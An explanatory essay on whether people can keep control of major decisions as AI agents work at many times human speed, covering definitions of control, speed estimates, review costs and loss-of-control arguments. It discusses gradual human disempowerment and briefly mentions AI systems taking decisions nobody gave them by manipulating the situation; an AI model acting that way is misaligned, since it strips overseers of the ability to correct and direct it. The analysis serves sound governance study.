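# Human control of major decisions when AI systems think and act much faster than people

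## What it means for people to control a decision

In AI governance, the question of human control is whether people can still settle the important matters in a company, an army or a state once AI systems do much of the thinking and acting there at many times human speed. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, argued in the paper *Control Inversion* that in the long run people could not, and compared them to a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than the executive does. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter on AI research, found the argument "quite persuasive". Judging it requires facts about speed and organisations, and also a definition of "control", because people use the word for several different things.

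Andon Labs put an AI system called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. According to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), Luna in effect acts as chief executive, choosing the products and setting the prices. The shop's own account, *On Running a Real Business*, was written in Luna's name in reply to sceptics. It says Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, including on supplier contacts, stock orders and staff schedules, most of them without human input. It also says Luna refers broken tools and strategic questions to "the Board".

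In August 2026 the shop dismissed an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reported that Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended the dismissal, which people reviewed and carried out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) noted that Luna had by then lost track of a policy it had written and needed a reminder. People gave the final approval, although both headlines credit the AI with the firing and Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the company's businesses, in Fortune (2026), as having no human decision-makers. The reviewers made the decision if they read the warnings and could have refused, but Luna made it if they would have approved whatever it recommended. The reported events are consistent with either interpretation.

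The stakes at a single boutique are low, and this one was losing money by September 2026, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). But larger firms are handing similar work to AI. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes AI systems that already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals at scale, while companies are still working out how much authority the software should have. If a wholesaler's systems set stock levels, prices and contract terms all week, and a manager reads a summary on Monday, it is much less obvious that the manager decides anything.

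Systems of this kind are AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as email or a payment account, without instruction at each step. Developers shape their behaviour partly through training by reward, in which they score what the system does and the training software adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes the resulting habits down as rules, so a manager cannot look up why an agent chose one supplier over another.

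People supervise AI agents in two ways. A person "in the loop" approves each act before the agent performs it, while a person "on the loop" watches the agent work and can intervene. Neither role guarantees that the person controls the decision. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that some automated systems include a person only as a formality, without allowing for that person's own judgment.

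### Three tests of control

A person controls a decision if they can understand it, can change it, and can do both before it takes effect. Understanding it means knowing what the decision is, what will probably follow from it and what the alternatives are. Changing it means altering or stopping it in a way that lasts. Speed threatens the timing condition most directly. A decision has bypassed the person with the right to make it if it takes effect before they could have understood and changed it.

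*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats comprehension, instruction and control as separate human abilities, but does not consider how quickly people must use them. Comprehension is understanding how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying what it should do. Control is keeping or regaining hold of a situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed, for example by pulling the plug. People can do that without understanding the system, which is useful in an emergency. But they also need instruction to steer the system and comprehension to know when to stop it.

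Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight mainly by timing. They use "control" for operational measures that work before or during an action, and "oversight" for review afterwards and for policy and governance. In their terms, the wholesaler's manager oversees last week's contracts and can at most control next week's, by changing the agents' limits. Reviewing decisions afterwards also depends on being able to undo them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work well on AI agents, particularly when their actions are irreversible, and that real-time monitoring is hard when agents act at superhuman speed and interact with one another.

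Economists who study organisations draw a related distinction between formal authority, which is the recognised right to make a decision, and real authority, which is actual influence over the outcome. The three tests check whether somebody with formal authority also has real authority. If a person signs a document without the time or knowledge to judge it, their approval is only nominal, and real authority lies with the person or system that prepared it. This gap is much older than AI. Manheim and Homewood cite a 2017 study of company boards by Cullen and Brennan, which found that directors cannot control, monitor and oversee a company all at once.

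### A thermostat, an autopilot, a lawyer and a head of state

A thermostat switches the heating on and off without its owner's approval each time, even while the owner is asleep. The owner still controls the temperature, because they chose 20 degrees, know roughly what the device will do and can turn the dial. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injector pumps, which run too fast for a person to supervise, so engineers control them by setting limits in advance. This works because the engineers can describe the whole system and the situations it will meet. Manheim and Homewood think such limits are impossible to design with present methods when the context shifts or the range of possible actions is open, as it is for an agent negotiating contracts.

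An autopilot holds the heading and altitude that the pilots have selected, and the pilots can disconnect it. In cruise they may have minutes to notice a fault, work out what it means and take over, but close to the ground they may have only seconds. The autopilot and the disconnect button are the same in both situations, so whether the pilots control the aircraft depends on whether they have enough time to respond.

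A lawyer's client is slower and less expert than the lawyer, and most clients could not follow all of the legal reasoning behind a settlement. They can still ask what it would cost them and what might happen at trial, get a second opinion, refuse the offer or change lawyers. So to pass the test of understanding, a client needs to know the consequences and the alternatives and have some independent way of checking the lawyer, but does not need to follow every step. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds a similar condition in the work of the philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz allows authority to rest on a good track record, without requiring people to follow the reasoning behind it, but only if they can assess that record for themselves.

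A constitutional monarch who signs what officials have drafted may understand the text perfectly and have a week to read it, but still lacks control because convention forbids a refusal. A president who receives a thousand-page bill an hour before the deadline can veto it but doesn't have time to understand it. In the monarch's case, people still control the decision, because ministers who answer to a parliament hold the real authority. If those ministers began to pass on whatever an AI agent had drafted without reading it, the monarch's role would stay the same, but possibly no person would be deciding.

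### Controlling the AI, or controlling what people care about

Aguirre sets a demanding standard. Meaningful human control of an AI system, in *Control Inversion*, requires five properties:

- comprehensibility: people can understand the system and what it is doing
- goal modification: they can change what it is trying to achieve
- behavioural boundaries: they can set limits that it keeps to
- decision override: they can countermand a particular decision
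- emergency shutdown: they can turn it off

Comprehensibility corresponds to the test of understanding, and the other properties are different ways of changing what the system does. Timing is not on the list, although it is central to the argument. Aguirre argues that the gap in speed, complexity and depth of thought between people and a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) would make control impossible or meaningless even if the system's goals matched ours. An override that arrives a day too late does not give people control, so each of the five properties has to hold within the time available for the decision.

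In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) start from what people want and treat the machine as secondary. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens without anyone acting. A farmer who has mastered the fields but cannot cook still goes hungry, however good the harvest. People care about the food supply, friendships, and the quality of goods and services, and Chin and colleagues argue that they might keep control of these without directly controlling AI systems. A delivery company already works this way with its drivers, setting routes, constraints and bonuses instead of driving the vehicles itself.

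Their definition also includes losses that Aguirre's list would leave out. For example, courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence may lose the ability to reach sound verdicts even if no AI system gains control of anything.

One worry about this approach is that it seems to approve of comfortable dependence. An AI system might feed and house a population very well, yet the population could not redirect the system if it tried. Rost draws on Philip Pettit's republican theory, in which freedom requires that nobody have an unchecked capacity to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. By that standard, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor dominates the people it looks after unless they can effectively contest what it does.

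Chin and colleagues answer this by requiring that people be able to reset their goals as well as have them met, so the well-fed population would fail their definition too. They also require the capacity to respond in time. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year cannot keep a room warm, however powerful the boiler. These conditions make their definition closer to Aguirre's than it first appears, because people who can reset their goals must have some control over whatever pursues those goals, and that control has to work fast enough to make a difference.

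People still disagree about how much control is enough. Voters and shareholders govern institutions whose inner workings they barely understand, which counts in favour of the looser standard. Rost replies that every such arrangement has relied on those who govern and those they govern having roughly equal mental powers, and that nobody has noticed this assumption because it has always held. If that is right, the long record of people steering experts is good evidence that people can control AI systems of roughly human ability, but rather weak evidence that they can control far more capable ones.

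### Which decisions are major

People don't need to control every decision, and trying to would defeat the purpose of using agents. Chin and colleagues separate strategic decisions, which are long-term and often ill-defined, from the tactical decisions that support them and the operational decisions that carry out the tactical ones. People can lose control of low-level decisions and still control higher-level ones, as with the thermostat. The important question about AI is therefore whether people keep control of major decisions.

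A decision is major if the stakes are large, if it is hard to reverse, or if it sets the terms on which later decisions will be made. An order of tinned seafood at Andon Market meets none of these conditions. Dismissing an employee has large stakes for that person. A long lease would be hard to get out of. A rule that lets Luna place any order below a certain sum without asking commits little money by itself, but it determines who will make hundreds of later choices. Constitutions set the terms for later decisions on a much larger scale. As Chin and colleagues observe, later generations inherit a structure of government and can often adjust it only slightly.

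People cannot always tell in advance which decisions are major. A thousand small contracts, each within an AI agent's limits, can leave a firm dependent on one supplier, even though no single contract was a major decision. Deciding what counts as routine is itself a major decision, because it determines which decisions agents can make without a manager. A firm that lets its agents judge which matters need a manager's attention has therefore delegated a major decision along with the routine work.

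### Delegation and disempowerment

Legislatures routinely delegate interest rates to central banks, and patients delegate surgery to surgeons. According to Rost, this works because whoever delegates can monitor the agent, assess its performance and take the power back. People who can revoke a delegation remain in control at the higher level, even while they control none of the daily details.

Disempowerment begins when people can no longer take back the authority they have delegated. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define its extreme form, permanent human disempowerment, as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring that influence. People could be alive and prosperous throughout. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not establish such an outcome. The transfer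 of authority must also erode people's ability to act for themselves, and people must lose the means of regaining control. Each step needs its own evidence. A slow loss of influence, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, could lead to the same outcome without a seizure of power.

In practice the difference can be hard to see, because people may keep the right to revoke an AI system's authority after losing the ability to use that right. The wholesaler's contract with its software vendor may allow cancellation at a month's notice. But if the firm has let its buyers go and nobody left on the staff knows the suppliers, cancelling would leave the shelves empty. The manager would have lost most of the real authority to end the arrangement, despite keeping the formal authority. Rost sensibly proposes that identifiable human institutions must hold any power to override or dissolve an AI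 authority, and that using this power must not demand abilities greater than theirs. The requirement should also account for time. If a firm needs six months to rebuild its purchasing department, the agents will keep making its purchasing decisions for those six months, whatever the manager has decided.

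## How much faster AI systems are, and at which tasks

The wholesaler that has let its buyers go needs six months to replace them. How much its AI agents decide in those six months depends on their speed ratio, which is the number of hours of comparable human work they do in one hour of clock time. At a ratio of 20, they do ten years of purchasing. Estimates of the ratio range from about 2 to several hundred, mainly because people mean different things by "faster". They may mean that one AI system thinks faster than one person, that a firm can run a thousand copies of it at once, or that the finished work arrives sooner.

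### The speed of one chain of thought

A language model writes its reasoning and answers as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *The Window is One Work Week*, the blogger prerat compares a model's output speed with human speech, which runs at about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second, assuming that people think in words roughly as fast as they talk. If a token counts as one word, a model that produces 50 tokens a second runs at 50 ÷ 2.5 = 20 times human speed. The post also mentions a fast version of OpenAI's GPT that produces 750 tokens a second. It gives the ratio for that model as 150, but the same arithmetic gives 300. English words average somewhat more than one token each, so the true ratios are probably nearer 15 and 225.

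A model can work with only a limited amount of text before it has to start afresh. prerat estimates the usable amount at about 200,000 tokens, equivalent to 22 hours of nonstop talking or roughly a work week of focused thinking for a person. A model running at 50 tokens a second gets through that amount in 67 minutes, and at 750 tokens a second it takes less than five minutes.

Speech, at 150 words a minute, is a rather arbitrary yardstick because people draft documents such as contracts much more slowly. Someone who writes 1,000 finished words in an eight-hour day averages about two a minute, and by that standard the slower model is some 1,400 times faster. On the other hand, a warehouse worker can see at a glance that a delivery is short, while a model might write several hundred tokens to work it out. Output speed is only loosely related to how much useful thinking the text contains.

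### Many copies at once

A firm can run many copies of the same model at once, which it can't do with its best employee. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced the result of a large search through DNA data (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). About 950 agents worked on the search for 21 hours, according to *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026). That is about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten years of work for a person who works 2,000 hours a year.

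An agent-hour is an hour for which an agent was running, so the agents did not necessarily do ten years of biology in less than a day. That hour may include waiting for a database or repeating what another agent had already tried, but it may also include far more reading than a biologist could manage in an hour. The search found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, but Anthropic's scientists did not know what it does. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. He also said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

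Extra copies of an AI system help most when the work divides into pieces that don't depend on one another, as work on a DNA database does. They help less in a negotiation, where each offer depends on the reply to the last one, so 950 agents would mostly be waiting for the other side to respond.

Copies also cost money, and everyday use is far below 950 agents per project. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Before June, total agent running time was still below total human working time. The number of copies is therefore growing quickly, although this ratio again measures running time rather than useful work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) put the median researcher's daily agent use in October at $2,400 at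 list prices, and at $23,000 for a researcher at the 90th percentile.

### Clock time to a finished result

The best-known measurements of what AI agents can finish come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) measures a task's length by the time human professionals need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In 2025 the horizon was doubling about every seven months. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

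A horizon of forty hours means that the model completes half of the tasks that would take a person forty hours. The model itself might need one hour for such a task, or sixty, so the horizon doesn't measure speed, although many people read it that way.

The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forty-hour horizon might then really be 17 hours, or 92. The doublings also aren't equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

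AI systems perform worse on tasks where software can't check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, though they rated the newest models "borderline above" the bar, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons at 80% success and found that estimates derived from METR's measurements were 33 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than in Google's.

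OpenAI's internal data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them without human intervention. EconoTimes gives the main results:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depended as much on the type of task as on its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that the increase since March may partly reflect changes in what researchers assigned to agents, rather than improved ability. The agents also do better with help. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of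 the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

A made-up example shows how failure rates affect speed. Suppose an agent spends half an hour on a task that would take a person six hours, a ratio of 12. It succeeds 35% of the time, and a person needs an hour to check each attempt. Each attempt then takes an hour and a half, and a good result takes 1 ÷ 0.35 = 2.9 attempts on average, or 4.3 hours. The ratio drops to 1.4. If the agent worked ten times faster, the ratio would rise only to 2.0, whereas a success rate of 79% at the original speed would raise it to 3.2. Skipping the check would bring the ratio back to 12, but about two in three results would be wrong.

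Measured speed-ups in AI research are about twofold. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This small pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much time either one saves over working without AI. METR also estimated that progress on an index of benchmark scores at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI probably caused much of the acceleration but found no decisive evidence.

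Some narrower jobs have sped up far more. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a run in which Claude models designed proteins that bind to chosen targets. The models had 48 hours of clock time and up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, enough to run 260 chips throughout. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that this work has historically taken protein engineers months per target. If "months" means three, the models were 45 times faster in calendar time. Much of that advantage comes from working through nights and weekends. Compared with the roughly 520 working hours in three months, the models were about 11 times faster, or more if one counts the several targets they handled at once.

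### Where "50 times" and "10 to 100 times" come from

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a powerful AI system would absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based the range on the models of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. Writing a 500-word page in twenty seconds is ten times the pace of speech, so this is the same kind of calculation as prerat's. He added that the physical world, or other software, might respond too slowly for the system to keep up that pace.

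*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes 300,000 copies of a model thinking at about 50 times human speed in September 2027, so that a year passes inside the project every week. Aguirre assumes the same speed for the company that outpaces its chief executive, but that comparison would work about as well with 30 or 100.

These numbers are plausible for thinking speed. Current output speeds imply that AI systems think 20 to 300 times as fast as people, and fifty is well within that range. But none of these numbers measures how fast an organisation gets things done, where evidence from AI research suggests a speedup of something like 2 times. Whole organisations could run at fifty times human speed only if most of the delays between a thought and its result disappeared.

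### What keeps its own pace

Software builds and tests take as long for an AI agent as for a person, as prerat points out. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect of such delays. If AI speeds up a share *p* of a job by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Suppose protein design takes three months and laboratory tests take one more month. Speeding up the design 45-fold makes the whole project 3.75 times faster. Instant design would make it only 4 times faster, because the month of testing remains. Similarly, OpenAI expects that the tasks in its own research that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's effort and become the bottlenecks, along with computing power.

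Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that delays of this kind would hold back even a superintelligent system. Luuk simulated agents that gain abilities by testing hypotheses, most of which are dead ends. Intelligence affects only which hypothesis an agent tests next. Every test takes a fixed time and thinking takes none, so in effect all the agents think infinitely fast.

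An agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*, the share of hypotheses that are productive. Its chance of a productive choice is therefore β + (1 − β)*r*. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a superintelligent agent with β = 0.9 has a chance of 0.91, and an ordinary one with β = 0.1 has a chance of 0.19. The superintelligent agent therefore advances 4.8 times faster. As productive hypotheses get rarer, this advantage rises toward a limit of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.

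How long each test took made a larger difference. An agent with perfect judgement needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, as in a laboratory, and 9.4 when each took 1, as in software. When Luuk required authorisation for some steps, the superintelligent agent's advantage in the software setting over one that searched almost at random fell from 77-fold to 18-fold. A better agent wastes little time on useless tests, so waiting for permission takes up a much larger share of its total time.

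The ceiling on the value of intelligence depends heavily on how Luuk set up the model. Nobody knows whether β should be 0.1 or 0.001 for an ordinary researcher, and with 0.001 the ceiling would be 900 instead of 9. A more intelligent agent might also invent a faster test, but the simulation doesn't allow for this. The finding about test times is more convincing because it depends only on the assumption that some tests can't be sped up. Luuk accepts that the protection is weaker in purely digital domains. This is a large exception, because payments, contracts and changes to who can log in to a company's systems can all be made entirely on computers.

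*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan in the magazine *Asterisk*, discusses how quickly AI systems can learn practical work. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that agents will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. That takes time, and people may not want agents to practise on them. Errors also do more damage in some jobs than in others, as when a flawed purchase does more harm than a flawed research summary.

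Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, replies that AI systems might learn enough from games, code, simulations and use inside AI companies to skip much of this apprenticeship. Narayanan agrees that this would count against the speed limit. They also disagree about which change to time. Narayanan expects companies to hand more of their management to AI gradually, over decades. Cotra points out that cautious fields such as medicine and law determine when AI takes over the last job, but the first explosive consequences could come within a few years from wherever adoption is fastest, most likely the AI companies themselves.

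Cotra proposed checking whether AI companies' internal records showed people deferring to AI systems across broad domains, for example by letting them lead teams, handle procurement and move significant sums of money. Narayanan accepted that this would be very strong evidence. OpenAI has since published mixed evidence. Its agents now run for more hours than its researchers work, but in August high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities.

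Some delays are more durable than others. A lorry takes three days to cross a continent whether a person or an AI system ordered the goods. A sales representative may take a day to answer an email, but once the supplier also installs an agent, the two systems could agree a contract in a minute. Courts follow timetables set by law, and people can impose other delays on purpose.

A very fast decision can also have a slow result. The wholesaler's goods arrive on Thursday however quickly the agent ordered them on Monday, but the firm may owe the money as soon as the agent confirms the order. A manager who wants to intervene has only until then. The rough estimates below therefore separate how fast the system decides from how fast the result follows. The figure of 20 assumes a model that writes 50 tokens a second, and the software and protein figures come from the worked examples.

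| Type of decision | Speed ratio in deciding | Speed ratio to the result | What holds up the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording a routine document | about 20 | about 20 if nobody checks it | readers |
| Ordering stock | about 20 | about 1 | delivery |
| Changing a piece of software | about 12 | about 1.4 | failed attempts and checking |
| Choosing which proteins to test | about 11 (45 by the calendar) | about 4 by the calendar | laboratory work |
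| Choosing a research direction | no reliable figure | about 2, judging by AI research | judgement, experiments, computing power |
| Settling or fighting a lawsuit | about 20 for the drafting | about 1 | court dates and the other side |

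## The argument that slow decision-makers will be bypassed

People worried about machines too fast to interrupt long before anyone built an AI agent. Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960) that people could lose control of a machine simply because they are slow. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought people could probably understand any machine they built eventually. But if the machine finishes its work first, their criticism comes too late, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work.

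Wiener was especially concerned with information. People control things by feedback, which means that they act, see what happened and adjust. A working off switch is therefore little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient has healthy muscles but cannot stand because the body no longer senses its own position. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner, who could have switched it off at any time, goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

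Wiener worried about machines' ability as well as their speed. Checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He compared intelligent machines to the educated Greek slaves of ancient Rome, who must often have dominated less intelligent masters. He thought that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He concluded that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot intervene, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

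*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, published in 2024 by AI Impacts, a research group on the long-term effects of AI, treats speed and ability as two separate arguments. In "loss of control via speed", AI makes technology and society change very quickly. People need time to make choices that are better than random, so their choices may come to have almost no effect on events. A fuller version, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, lists several things that could speed up: the work AI systems take over from people, the development of new AI systems, the invention of other technologies such as weapons, and social change. The speed ratio measures only the first of these. The page also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worried in 2021 that the time between the first serious warning signs and the arrival of highly capable AI might be short,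 leaving researchers and governments little chance to act on the warnings.

In "loss of control via inferiority", AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions to them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* says "better" can mean wiser, cheaper or faster, so speed is one reason to hand decisions over. AI systems may also take over decisions that nobody gave them, by manipulating the situation.

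Both arguments end with the prediction that a future outside human control will be bad for people. That prediction needs separate support, since people could lose control to systems that treat them well.

### The argument in five steps

Combining the two arguments, and leaving out the prediction about how things turn out, gives the following:

1. AI agents make far more decisions per hour than people can review.
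2. Waiting for a person to review a decision is costly.
3. The agents' decisions are good enough to act on without review.
4. So most decisions take effect before anyone has reviewed them.
5. Together, those decisions settle the major questions.

If all of this is true, people no longer decide the major questions, though they keep their formal authority. Step 4 follows fairly naturally from the first three, at least for organisations that respond to costs. Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4 and needs its own support, because an organisation could leave ten thousand orders for printer paper unreviewed without giving up any important decision.

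### How many decisions one person can review

Suppose a firm uses ten AI agents for work in which a person would make 20 decisions a day. If each agent works 50 times as fast as a person, it makes 1,000 decisions a day, and the ten together make 10,000. An overseer who spends six minutes on each review can check 80 decisions in an eight-hour day, or 0.8% of the total. The firm would need 125 overseers to review every decision.

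The problem also arises at speed ratios well below 50. At a ratio of 2, the agents make 400 decisions a day and the overseer sees 20% of them. Ten human buyers would make 200, and their manager could give six minutes to only 40%. Managers have always left most decisions unreviewed, relying on spending limits, spot checks and their knowledge of the staff. Adding agents has the same effect as speeding them up, because 500 agents at human speed also make 10,000 decisions a day. Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, or about one for every four people. This is an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models.

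Spot checks still work well for finding common mistakes. If 5% of the 10,000 decisions are flawed, a random sample of 80 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If only one decision that day is disastrous, the sample has a 0.8% chance of including it. Spot checks can therefore help people judge whether the agents are generally competent, but they are unlikely to catch a rare major decision.

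### What waiting costs

In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (apenwarr.ca, 2026), Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the software company Tailscale, presents the title as the usual rule of thumb in software. Pennarun gives the example of a bug fix that takes 30 minutes to write. Getting a colleague to review it takes about five hours. If the firm's software architects must first approve a design, it takes a week, and if another team has to schedule the work, it takes three months. An AI system might write the fix in 3 minutes instead of 30, but getting it reviewed would still take about five hours.

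These figures come from Pennarun's experience and nobody has measured them, but his explanation is convincing. Almost all of the extra time is spent waiting for someone to become free. If the review takes six minutes, it accounts for only 2% of the five hours. A firm could remove most of the delay by keeping a reviewer on call, as hospitals do with surgeons. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day would make about 600 during a five-hour wait, but only about 12 during a six-minute one. Often the agent doesn't have to stop, because it can work on other things while it waits for one decision.

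Pennarun also thinks it is a mistake to stop reviewing AI output, because errors get more expensive as a company grows, which is why large companies put up with so many layers of review. He says people are tempted to stop because they reason that if the output is 100 times cheaper, each piece needs to deliver only 1% of the value.

Whether to review a decision depends on what a bad one would cost. Suppose a review costs $40, including the delay, and catches 80% of bad decisions. If 5% of decisions are bad, a review prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of the loss a bad decision would cause, so it is worthwhile when that loss exceeds $1,000. If the agents improve until only 0.5% of their decisions are bad, the threshold rises to $10,000. If competition from faster rivals also makes delay more expensive, raising the total cost of a review to $80, the threshold rises to $20,000.

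A firm that follows this rule keeps reviewing its most important decisions, which counts against step 5. But each improvement in the agents gives the firm a good reason to review less, even if nobody there wants to remove people from the process. The rule also leaves out harm to anyone outside the firm. An agent's bad decision might cost the firm $5,000 and its customers $1 million, and the firm would still skip the review.

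### Are AI decisions good enough?

Epoch AI has tested this on its own work. In the first round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (summarised in Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

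The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to design experiments that anyone could act on. Hong reported that the six models Epoch tested in November, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of the employee standard.

The October scores slightly understate what AI can do for Epoch, because staff had already removed basic chart-making from the test after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. If a test drops tasks as models master them, the remaining tasks will mostly be ones that models fail.

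Other tests find AI falls short of professionals but is improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, to a standard a paying client would accept. When the index launched, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

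Ethan Mollick, who writes a newsletter on using AI, is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he asked whether Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and answered "almost". He still found areas where it falls well behind people, but the gaps are no longer simple errors, so they are harder to describe. They are probably also harder for an overseer to spot.

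All of these tests compare AI with skilled professionals, but step 3 requires less than professional-level skill. An agent's decision is good enough to act on if waiting for a better one would do more harm than acting on it. Current agents often pass this easier test for low-stakes, reversible decisions, such as how many candles a boutique should order, and firms already use them for such decisions. Hong, Burnham and Bye found that models did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at open-ended work that needs judgement. Major decisions are mostly open-ended, which is a good reason to keep people in charge of them at present.

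That reason may not last. A reader's comment on *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, an essay by an AI researcher, describes how it could disappear at the top of a company. A board asks its chief executive to consult an AI system. Each time the chief executive overrules the system and is wrong, shareholders trust the system a little more. They might also remember the dramatic failures and forget the times when the chief executive was right. Their beliefs about the AI's judgement affect who decides, even if those beliefs are wrong.

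### People can use AI too

AI Impacts replies to the speed argument that the pace at which people can take part isn't fixed, because AI will speed up human decisions as well. The essay *Ten counter-arguments* agrees, and says the phrase "very rapid" change is too vague. If it means a few months, which is very fast for legislation, people could speed up much of their own decision-making to match. On this view, the only dangerous case is the extreme one, in which a superintelligent system acts within minutes.

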